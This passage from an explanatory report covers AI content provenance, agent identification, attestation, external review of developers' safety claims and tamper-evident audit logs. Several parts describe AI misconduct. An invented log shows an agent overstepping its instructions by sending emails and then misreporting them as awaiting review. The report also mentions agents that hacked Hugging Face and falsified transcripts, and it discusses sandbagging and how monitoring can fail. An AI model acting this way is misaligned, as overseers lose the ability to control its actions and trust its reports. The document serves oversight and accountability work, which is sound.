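Using signed records and watermarks together helps only if somebody compares them. In March, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that the two can contradict each other. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model, and gave each an invisible Pixel Seal watermark. They then attached a C2PA manifest saying that someone had edited the picture in a photo editor, and left out the field for declaring an AI origin. C2PA's rules don't require that field.

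All 500 manifests were valid, and all 500 watermarks still marked the pictures as AI-made. When the team uploaded an example to Content Credentials Verify, the public checking site, the results showed the picture as edited by a person, with no mention of AI. The site also showed a warning that the certificate was unrecognised, because the researchers had issued their own. A certificate from a trusted company would have removed that warning.

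Their remedy is a program that reads both signals and flags any image that carries the watermark but has a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including some that were compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The test conditions were favourable, since the team controlled both the watermark and the signature, used one very robust watermark, and included no genuine photographs with honest manifests. The program would also fail without warning if the watermark were no longer detectable, because only the misleading manifest would remain.

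Still, the check takes little effort, and it seems hard to justify a verification site that ignores a watermark it could read. The site should present a mismatch as a reason to look further, because some mismatches will have innocent explanations. A designer may sign the edits to a picture without knowing that a colleague generated it with AI, or someone may have used an AI tool to make a small repair to a real photograph.

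### Determined removal and open-weight models

All these results concern ordinary handling or simple omissions. The methods do much worse against someone who tries to defeat them. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that an attacker who knows how a fingerprint works can often stop it from recognising a copy by making changes that people can't see. For some fingerprints, the attacker can also make an unrelated picture match a registered one. They did not attack the watermarks, but they cite earlier work proving that generative tools can remove invisible watermarks hidden in pixels. They conclude that a match should only point to a record for someone to check, and should never count as proof that content is authentic.

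A company that hosts a model can add a watermark to everything the model produces, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model controls the software around it and can leave that step out. Nemecek and colleagues, for example, switched off the watermarking step that comes with Stable Diffusion XL so that it wouldn't interfere with their own watermark. Developers can instead train a watermark into the model's weights, which makes it harder to remove, but anyone who has the weights can still try to remove it by retraining them.

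Watermarks will therefore mostly identify content from people who use mainstream products and don't try to hide their use of AI. That is still useful, since careless sharing probably accounts for much of the AI content that misleads people. But a fraudster can choose a model that doesn't watermark its output, so a missing watermark should not reassure anyone who has reason to suspect fraud.

Developers also have a commercial reason not to mark their output. Fábrega and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI decided in 2024 not to watermark ChatGPT's text partly because it might lose users. A company that marks its output could lose customers to rivals that don't, which is one argument for a legal duty that covers all developers.

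### The European duty to mark

Article 50 of the EU AI Act creates separate duties for providers of generative systems and for the deployers that use them. Under Article 50(2), providers must give synthetic audio, images, video and text a machine-readable mark that others can detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose when they publish deepfakes or AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

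The Act does not specify a marking technique, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in final form on 10 June 2026, does. For most images, audio and video, it calls for providers to use both digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Signing the code is voluntary, and according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), following it does not guarantee compliance with the Act.

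Plain text can't carry metadata, so one layer of marking is enough. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, and may leave shorter text unmarked. This threshold is reasonable because 200 tokens gave strong evidence in the worked green-list example and 20 gave almost none. Most chat replies, reviews and social media posts of a few sentences therefore need no mark.

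The final Code makes fingerprinting and logging of outputs optional. The first draft required them "where necessary". Both would help to identify text and pictures that have lost their marks, but they involve keeping records of what users generated, which reduces their privacy. Detecting AI content that has no marks is also optional, because the drafters thought the methods too immature.

Providers must offer a detector, free in most cases. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a public signal in the file that shows which detector to use. Without this, a journalist with a suspicious picture would have to try each company's tool. SynthID's four-company portal partly solves this problem.

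Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force six days earlier, gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market, but gave deployers no extra time. For four months, a publisher could therefore have to label a deepfake even though the provider of the older tool that produced it did not yet have to mark it. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reports experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. Slaughter and May also ask who is liable when someone strips a robust mark and the unmarked deepfake spreads on a large platform, which the Code leaves open.

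California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in their output, offer users the option of a visible one and supply a free detector. Under 2025 amendments, the act takes effect on 2 August 2026. From January 2027, large platforms must also show users the provenance data in a file and not knowingly strip it. The EU Code only encourages these steps. The platform requirements are similar to US medicine wholesalers' legal duty to pass on records.

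China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, put more of the work on platforms. Providers must add hidden labels in metadata and, for many kinds of content, visible labels too. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden labels and tell users whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. "Suspected" applies when a file has no label but the platform finds signs of AI. This category catches some content that a rule based only on marks would miss, but it relies on the kind of detector that can be wrong about most of what it flags.

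### Whether labels change what people believe

The laws rest on the assumption that labels help people judge content better, which experiments only partly support. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in headlines and willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether people or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole story without supervision.

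Labels may have even less effect on how persuasive arguments are. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI wrote the message, some that a human expert did, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by about 10 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. An argument's quality doesn't depend on whether an AI wrote it, which makes this result less worrying.

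A video of something that never happened is different, because it is only useful as evidence if it is real. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video confession. Many participants still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, even when they had read and believed a warning that the video was fake.

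Labels can also change how people judge content that has none. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) call this *The Implied Truth Effect*. In one of their experiments, participants said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when no headline carried a warning. When some false headlines carried warnings, participants would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without warnings. Some readers apparently took a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story. When the researchers also put "true" labels on accurate headlines, the figure for unlabelled false headlines dropped to 26.9%.

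Those warnings were about truth, so an "AI" label may have a weaker effect on how readers judge the unlabelled posts around it. But such an effect could still occur on social media, where most of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues identified had no platform label. If readers come to expect a label on AI content, they could find unlabelled deepfakes more convincing. Platforms could reduce this risk by saying next to the label that many AI-made posts have none, though the experiments described here did not test such a notice.

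## Verifying which system acted and whether claims about it hold

Even if the Philadelphia murder tip had carried a perfect watermark, the police would have learned from it only that some company's model had probably written the tip. They would still have needed to find out who was running the model and whether to believe the company's assurances about it. "Verification" can refer to three separate questions: which agent took an action and who runs it, which model produced an output, and whether a developer's safety claims are true.

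Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents started from the same release have identical weights, and so the same weights hash. Knowing the model therefore doesn't tell an investigator which agent acted. An operator can also replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. Even if the tip had arrived with Anthropic's signature and a mathematical proof that Haiku 4.5 wrote it, the police would still not have known whether the model was safe to use on random web pages.

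### Identifying an agent and its operator

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving identifiers to instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session with Claude 3. It compares these to aircraft identifiers, which let people look up information about a particular Boeing 747. A bank or website could likewise look up an agent before dealing with it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) calls the information attached to an identifier an "agent card" and suggests that the identifier could link each action to the agent, its user, developer and deployer.

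An identifier that an agent merely states proves little, because any program can copy it. To prevent impersonation, the operator's software can sign the important parts of each web request, such as the address, time and content, and the website can check the signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a general method for this, called HTTP Message Signatures, in 2024.

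Someone still has to connect the signing key to an accountable person or company. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which mean something only within one provider's system, from global ones that work across the internet. A provider that can map one to the other can confirm that an agent exists without publishing its customer's name, but only while it keeps its records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways to govern AI systems while they run, reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google's cloud service for 90. The Philadelphia tip took 72 days to come to light, which is longer than the first period but shorter than the second.

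Standards for verifying which AI system acted were still incomplete in 2026. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' reasoning or tool calls, but according to Ansari, these signatures let the provider check its own records and do not give outsiders proof of origin. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 survey, found no technical standard that covers a whole delegation, starting with the user's first grant of authority, and no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

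Any such scheme is hard to apply to an agent that omits its identifier. A company that hosts agents can sign all their outgoing requests so that the agents cannot omit the signatures, but someone running an open-weight model at home can leave them out. A website could refuse unsigned requests, though *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, notes that this is easier for services that deal only with agents. A payment service built for agents could require identifiers. A police tip line has to accept messages from human witnesses, who have no identifiers and may want to stay anonymous, and an unsigned tip from an agent would look the same as theirs.

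Delegation between agents can hide who authorised an action. Suppose a user lets a shopping agent spend up to $500 on a flight, and it passes the booking to another company's agent. If the second agent shows only its own identifier, the airline can't tell who authorised the purchase. One remedy is a chain of signed permissions. The user signs the $500 limit, the first agent signs a permission for the second that is no broader than that limit, and the airline checks both. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent could also split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, in which case an investigator could follow the same chain backwards.

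The delegation chain shows who passed authority to whom, but not whether the second agent received an accurate account of what the user wanted. Ansari considered including chains that also verify intent, but dropped them because he found at most one academic source and no commercial product.

Identifiers also carry risks. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal them or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

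### Remote attestation

Identifying the operator doesn't show which model it used. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and warns that the output alone is not a reliable way to tell which model ran.

Remote attestation uses hardware to identify the software on a distant server. The server needs a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine that even its administrator should not be able to read or alter, and a chip with a secret signing key. As the software loads, the chip hashes it and stores the results, called measurements. The check then goes as follows:

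1. The user's program sends the server a random number.
2. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the random number and a public key that the protected software has just created.
3. The user's program checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the random number to make sure that the report is new.
4. It compares the measurements with published values for software that the user trusts.
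5. It encrypts the prompt with the public key from the report, so that only the attested software can read it.

The report must also cover a hash of the model's weights. Otherwise it identifies the program that runs the model but not the model itself.

Attestation slows a machine only slightly, because the machine does its normal work plus some encryption. In tests that the company Phala published in 2024, most language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chip slowed by less than 7%. When Ansari checked in May 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered attested inference (inference means running a trained model to get an answer) through their ordinary model interfaces. He expects they could within two or three years, and blames the delay on their product decisions, since the technology already exists.

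A valid attestation report shows that approved software started on a genuine chip. The software may still have a flaw that an attacker can exploit later, and the user has to trust the chip maker. The hardware's owners also have the best chance to tamper with it, which matters most if the operator is the party under suspicion.

### Statistical tests of an interface

A customer can test, without the provider's help, whether the provider has substituted a different model. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the provider's interface and to a reference copy of the model, then compares the answers. A single answer reveals little because a model's outputs are partly random, but many answers can reveal differences in how often each model produces particular words.

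Suppose the reference model, asked for a number from one to ten, picks seven 40% of the time, and a cheaper substitute picks it 30% of the time. If the tester asks each of them *n* times, the gap between the two rates, measured in standard deviations, is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p* is their average. With 100 questions each, *z* is about 1.5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. With 1,000 each, *z* is about 4.7, which is strong evidence of a difference. But if the provider sends only one request in ten to the substitute, the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to one, and the tester needs about 100,000 questions to get the same result.

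Practical tests compare whole answers to many prompts. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial interfaces for Meta's open-weight Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the weights Meta released. A provider might have compressed the weights to save memory or added its own instructions, so a difference does not prove that the provider cheated.

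The tester also needs a reference copy of the model, and if the model is closed, only the developer has one. Customers of a closed model can compare its answers with last month's, but this reveals only a change, not which model they had to begin with. A dishonest provider might recognise the test prompts and send them to the right model. The test also relies on many answers, so it can't show which model wrote a single message, such as the murder tip.

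### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A proof of inference applies to a single answer. The provider publishes a commitment, a value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider produces a proof that the committed model generated it from the given prompt. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. Faking a proof would require breaking the underlying cryptography, so the checker doesn't have to trust the provider or a chip maker.

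In November 2026 Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype of such a system. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
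| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Overhead per GPU, compared with ordinary use | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |

Two months earlier, Ansari had estimated that proofs of inference were five to ten years away and noted that demonstrations existed for small models. FlashProve goes beyond small models, but its 72-fold overhead is still far too high to prove every chat message.

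Proving a random sample of answers would take much less computing than proving all of them. If a provider proved one answer in a thousand, it would need about 7% more computing. A provider that used the wrong model for 1% of its answers would escape a check of 1,000 random ones about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000). The provider would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the checker had picked, because otherwise it could use the right model for only those.

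The checking software could also be wrong. The FlashProve team proved its protocol sound in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean to compare with the fast one meant for daily use, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

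A correct proof does not show whether the committed weights are the ones that safety testers examined. Testers can fix this by requiring proofs during their tests and recording the commitment, which customers can later compare with the one they receive. The proof also does not show that the answer is true or who sent it to the police.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated each mechanism's readiness and then considered how it would fare against four kinds of adversary, each at three levels of capability: a developer, a deployer, a user and someone who modifies the model. The table omits cases where a mechanism did not apply.

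| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts and request tracing | Deployable now | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Signed tool calls | Deployable now | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Attested inference | 2 to 3 years | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hardware certificate for each output | 5 to 10 years | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Proofs of inference | 5 to 10 years | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Reports of capability tests | Deployable now | 4 | 3 | 2 |

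"Deployable" is a generous label, because it means only that a major provider sells something the mechanism could build on. None of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms and agreed on five, but was stricter about signed tool calls.

Reports of capability tests rate well in the table even though the developer usually writes them, and Ansari found no provider that signs its results cryptographically. Researchers have worked out how to prove that a model with secret weights got a particular score on a particular test. Such a proof would stop a developer from testing one model and selling another, but someone would still have to judge whether the test was the right one.

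### What an outside reviewer needs to see

A claim that a model is safe usually depends on a long argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, which broadly means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The section argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if such misalignment did occur.

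To judge whether a model has hidden capabilities, a reviewer needs full transcripts of the tests, in case the model failed some of them on purpose. To judge whether it has undetected misalignment, the reviewer needs details of how the company trained it. For safeguards, the most useful records are of what they missed, because records of successful detections alone would not reveal gaps. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the report itself that one of its classifiers had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months.

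Reviewers also need the raw data behind any summary. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish the conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on its own tests and other evidence from after the model's release.

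### METR's October 2026 review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict on the August report in their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

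This kind of agreement doesn't last. If the models are safe mostly because they can't yet do enough damage, each more capable model requires a new argument that it is safe, and METR doubted the methods for making that argument.

METR had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led its reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version had no way to correct their more favorable view of the safeguards.

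Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could find weaknesses in the argument but could not look for evidence that the company had not included. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### Access, secrecy and independence

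Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto publication.

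METR published an early result on November 5 in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). With much more access than it had for its lightweight October review, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The October review had appeared without redactions, so although METR now had better evidence, readers had to take more of it on trust.

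Developers have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. It said the November redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Transcripts can also contain users' private conversations, which is a reason to show reviewers samples with names removed or have them work inside the company's systems.

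One way to handle secrecy is to let a reviewer see everything and report on what the public cannot see. In its November assessment, METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. For its March 2026 review of a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted text and judged whether the redactions were reasonable. This approach works only if readers trust the reviewer, so the reviewer's independence matters more when less evidence is published.

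SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. The new terms, which came a month after the essay, removed the veto, but because they are voluntary, they do not oblige Anthropic to keep the evaluators.

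Financial auditing has stricter rules on independence and access to records. Auditors of US public companies may not own shares in their clients, and a public board inspects the audit firms. An auditor who can't get the necessary records has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. The client still chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors aren't fully independent either. Auditors have detailed accounting standards to check a company's books against, while AI evaluators have no agreed standard for what counts as "low" risk.

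A government reviewer could have powers that a company can't revoke. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to disclose evidence about their safety practices and empowers public bodies to verify it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) support this approach but say the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Independent experts may be hard to find. One member of the group that wrote the report has since moved to Anthropic, and one of the group's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

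## Audit trails: what to record and how to show it was not changed

An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets someone else reconstruct what a system did. It has to make sense to a person who did not build the system, was not watching at the time and may not trust the people who were. Outside reviewers can judge only the records they receive, and those usually come from the company under review.

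Ordinary debugging logs rarely meet this standard. Programmers write them to find faults, so the contents change between software versions, and many programs overwrite old entries after a few days. Live monitoring means watching events as they happen so that a person or program can step in, but a monitor may raise an alarm without keeping any record. In an audit, somebody compares records with a rule or a claim, and the audit trail is part of the evidence.

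The same data can serve live monitoring and later reconstruction, but only if the designers plan for both. In August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, released a logging guide for federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the guide includes a self-assessment of whether an organisation's logs are usable in practice and whether the data arrive in time.

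### What an investigator needs

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises organisations to keep at least the prompts they send to a model, its outputs, its tool calls and its searches of any document store. It notes that AI incidents appear in the application and the meaning of the text, not in the underlying infrastructure. The server that sent the Philadelphia murder tip was presumably working normally, so a log of server faults would have shown nothing wrong.

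An investigator of an agent's actions needs a somewhat longer list.

| Field | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether testers examined this version, and who else is using it |
| Instructions, with every change | What the operator asked for and what it ruled out |
| Permissions | Whether the agent got around a restriction or used access it already had |
| Tool calls, with exact inputs | What the agent did or tried to do |
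| Tool results | What the agent had read before each step |
| Approvals and refusals | Whether a person agreed, who it was and what that person saw |
| Safeguard decisions | Whether a filter blocked the action, allowed it or never checked it |
| Timestamps and entry numbers | The order of events, and which entries match another organisation's records |

Investigators may need an agent's tool results to classify an event, even though these take up a lot of space. The US guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) covers "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. If an agent sends a file to a stranger because a web page contained a hidden order to do so, the guidance treats the action as instructed. An investigator who had a record of the agent's actions, but not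 of the pages it read, could not tell whether there had been such an order.

A record of one session does not show why the agent had its permissions. Sidhu and colleagues therefore want organisations to keep records of their own decisions too, including design changes after launch, the safeguards they documented, the risks they assumed and how staff were supposed to raise concerns. They also warn that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the text users supply, and that current agents' memory systems may not be good enough for an investigation. Systems with several agents working together are especially difficult.

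### Reconstructing an event

Here is an invented log from a small company that uses an agent to chase late payments.

| No. | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | Session starts | Model version 4.1. Instructions: "Draft reminders for overdue invoices. Staff will send them." Permissions: read invoices, save drafts, send email |
| 2 | 09:00:41 | Tool call | Search for overdue invoices |
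| 3 | 09:00:42 | Tool result | Three invoices |
| 4 | 09:02:10 | Tool call | Save three drafts |
| 5 | 09:02:11 | Tool result | Error: drafts folder unavailable |
| 6 | 09:02:30 | Safeguard | Checked wording of three emails: allowed |
| 7 | 09:02:31 | Tool call | Send three emails to customers |
| 8 | 09:02:32 | Tool result | Three emails sent |
| 9 | 09:03:05 | Final message | "The three reminders are ready for your review." |

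The agent found the invoices and wrote the reminders, but could not save them. Twenty seconds later it sent them, although its instructions left the sending to staff. No restriction prevented this, because somebody had given the agent permission to send email, which the task didn't require. The safeguard checked the wording of the emails but not whether the agent should be sending them. A manager who read only the final message would have wrongly thought that the reminders were still waiting to be sent.

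Each entry matters to this account. Entry 5 makes the event look like the "persistence" that Anthropic described, because without it the agent would seem to have ignored its instructions for no reason. Without the list of permissions in entry 1, an investigator might waste a day looking for a security hole.

The log contains no approval for the emails, but an employee may have approved them over the phone. The company can rule that out only if its software requires every approval to be logged. The log also doesn't show whether the three customers owed any money.

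### Hash chains

Suppose the manager who gave the agent permission to send email would like entries 7 and 8 to disappear. In an ordinary text file, the manager could simply delete them. A hash chain makes the deletion detectable. The software stores a hash with each entry, which it computes from that entry and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the entry and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Every hash therefore depends on all the earlier entries. Deleting entries 7 and 8 changes the last hash in the log, so anyone who kept a copy of the original one can tell that something is wrong.

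If nobody outside the company kept a copy, the chain gives little protection. The manager could delete the entries and take a fraction of a second to recompute the hashes after them. Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, because the first six entries are a valid chain by themselves.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking the timestamps of documents in this way in 1991. They co-founded a company called Surety, which in 1995 began printing a hash in The New York Times every week. Anyone who wanted to change an old record undetected would have had to change every library's copy of the newspaper.

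Hash chains are also slow to check. To confirm that one entry belongs to the log, a checker has to process that entry and every later one, which could mean a billion entries for a large AI service.

### Merkle trees

The cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised a faster structure in 1979. For a log with eight entries, the software first hashes each entry, which gives *h*₁ to *h*₈. It then hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, and pairs the rest in the same way to get *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. Another round of pairing gives *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈. Hashing those two together gives a single value, called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

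Suppose a customer has the root and wants proof that the log includes entry 3. The company sends the entry and three hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The customer's program then does the following:

1. It hashes entry 3 to get *h*₃.
2. It hashes *h*₃ with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄.
3. It hashes *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ to get *h*₁₂₃₄.
4. It hashes *h*₁₂₃₄ with *h*₅₆₇₈ and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, entry 3 is in the log. This is an inclusion proof, and the customer can check it without receiving the other seven entries. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. Thirty hashes are enough for a billion entries and, at 32 bytes each, take up less than a kilobyte.

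An inclusion proof covers one version of the log, but the log keeps growing. A consistency proof shows that a newer version still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose an auditor recorded the root when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The company sends *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. The auditor's program hashes *h*₁₂₃₄ with *h*₅₆ to recompute the old root. It then hashes *h*₅₆ with *h*₇₈ to get *h*₅₆₇₈, and hashes *h*₁₂₃₄ with that to get the new root. If the results match the recorded old root and the log's current root, nobody has altered the first six entries.

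A dishonest company could still keep two trees, one to show customers and another to show investigators. All the proofs would work within each tree, so no one would discover the deception unless a customer and an investigator compared roots. Outside organisations called witnesses do this comparison routinely. They receive each new root, check that it is consistent with the last one they saw, and sign it. If investigators accept only roots that several witnesses have signed, the company can't show them a separate history unless those witnesses help it.

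Witnesses don't need to see any entries, so they could include a regulator, an auditor or even a competitor. But they can't protect entries added since the last root, so a company that sends out a root every hour can rewrite up to an hour of its log.

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip 81 days after the model sent it. If witnesses had signed the log's root in July, the company could have shown that the log it relied on in October had not changed since. The police would still have had to take Anthropic's word that the log was accurate to begin with.

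### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of these methods protects web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks the site's certificate. Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and for most sites any one of them can issue a certificate. One careless or compromised authority can therefore endanger sites that have never dealt with it.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One of them, for Google's sites, let someone spy on users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The security company Fox-IT investigated and found that DigiNotar had generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder had taken over, and that someone had tampered with the logs. Investigators could still learn something from suspicious entries, but they could not conclude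 from a lack of such entries that nothing had happened.

Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, and published its specification in 2013. A certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs, which are Merkle trees that different organisations run. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. The website presents the timestamps with its certificate, and the browser checks them. Anyone can search the logs, so a bank can look for certificates in its name that it never requested.

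In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested, issued by a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. Symantec said its staff had issued 23 test certificates without the site owners' knowledge. Google found several more in the logs within a few minutes. Symantec looked again and reported another 164, as well as 2,458 for web addresses that nobody had registered. After outsiders used the logs to find further problems in 2017, the main browsers gradually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

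Participation became nearly universal because browsers required it. Google's Chrome required logging for one premium type of certificate from 2015 and for every certificate issued after April 2018. Apple introduced a similar rule in October 2018. Chrome users would see a full-page warning if a site's certificate was not logged, so an authority that refused to log would have had trouble finding customers.

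Someone still has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, an address where the company runs a widely used internet service. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025.

AI companies could copy the Merkle trees and the witnesses, but they couldn't make their logs public, because agents' logs are full of customers' private information. They also have no equivalent of the browser, which rejects unlogged certificates. An agent's email is delivered whether or not anyone has logged it. The nearest substitute is a gateway, a program that all of an agent's tool calls must go through. If the gateway carries out a call only after the log has accepted its entry, unlogged calls fail, much as unlogged certificates do.

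### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed what is in it, and it is complete if everything relevant is in it. Hashes and witnesses help only with integrity. If the software never recorded an event, the hash tree has no gap where the event should be, and every proof still verifies.

A gateway makes a log more complete, but if the agent finds another route to the internet, its actions there leave no entries. The US guidance advises developers to restrict agents' network access, route what remains through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations "frequently". Investigators can also compare the log with records that the operator doesn't control, such as a bank's list of payments or the tip records of the Philadelphia police. If a payment appears in the bank's list but not in the agent's log, the comparison reveals an omission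 that hashing the log could not.

A monitored system should not control its own log. An agent that can write to its log may be able to falsify entries before the software hashes them, and the tree will then preserve the false entries unchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. It found small falsifications by the agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and reported that its data did not capture a small part of the activity. The gateway should therefore write the log from outside the agent's environment, using credentials that the agent can't reach.

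A complete and accurate log may still not alert anyone to a problem. People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents that Yan and colleagues (2025) studied at a large provider of generative AI. The figure covers faults in a cloud service, so it doesn't measure how often monitors miss an agent that exceeds its task. It also leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed. But it suggests that a company relying only on its own alarms will learn of many failures late or not at all. In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set up channels through which outsiders can report problems. These reports also help investigators decide which of millions of log entries to read first. If a customer reports a strange email that arrived at 9:02, for example, they can start with the entries from around that time.

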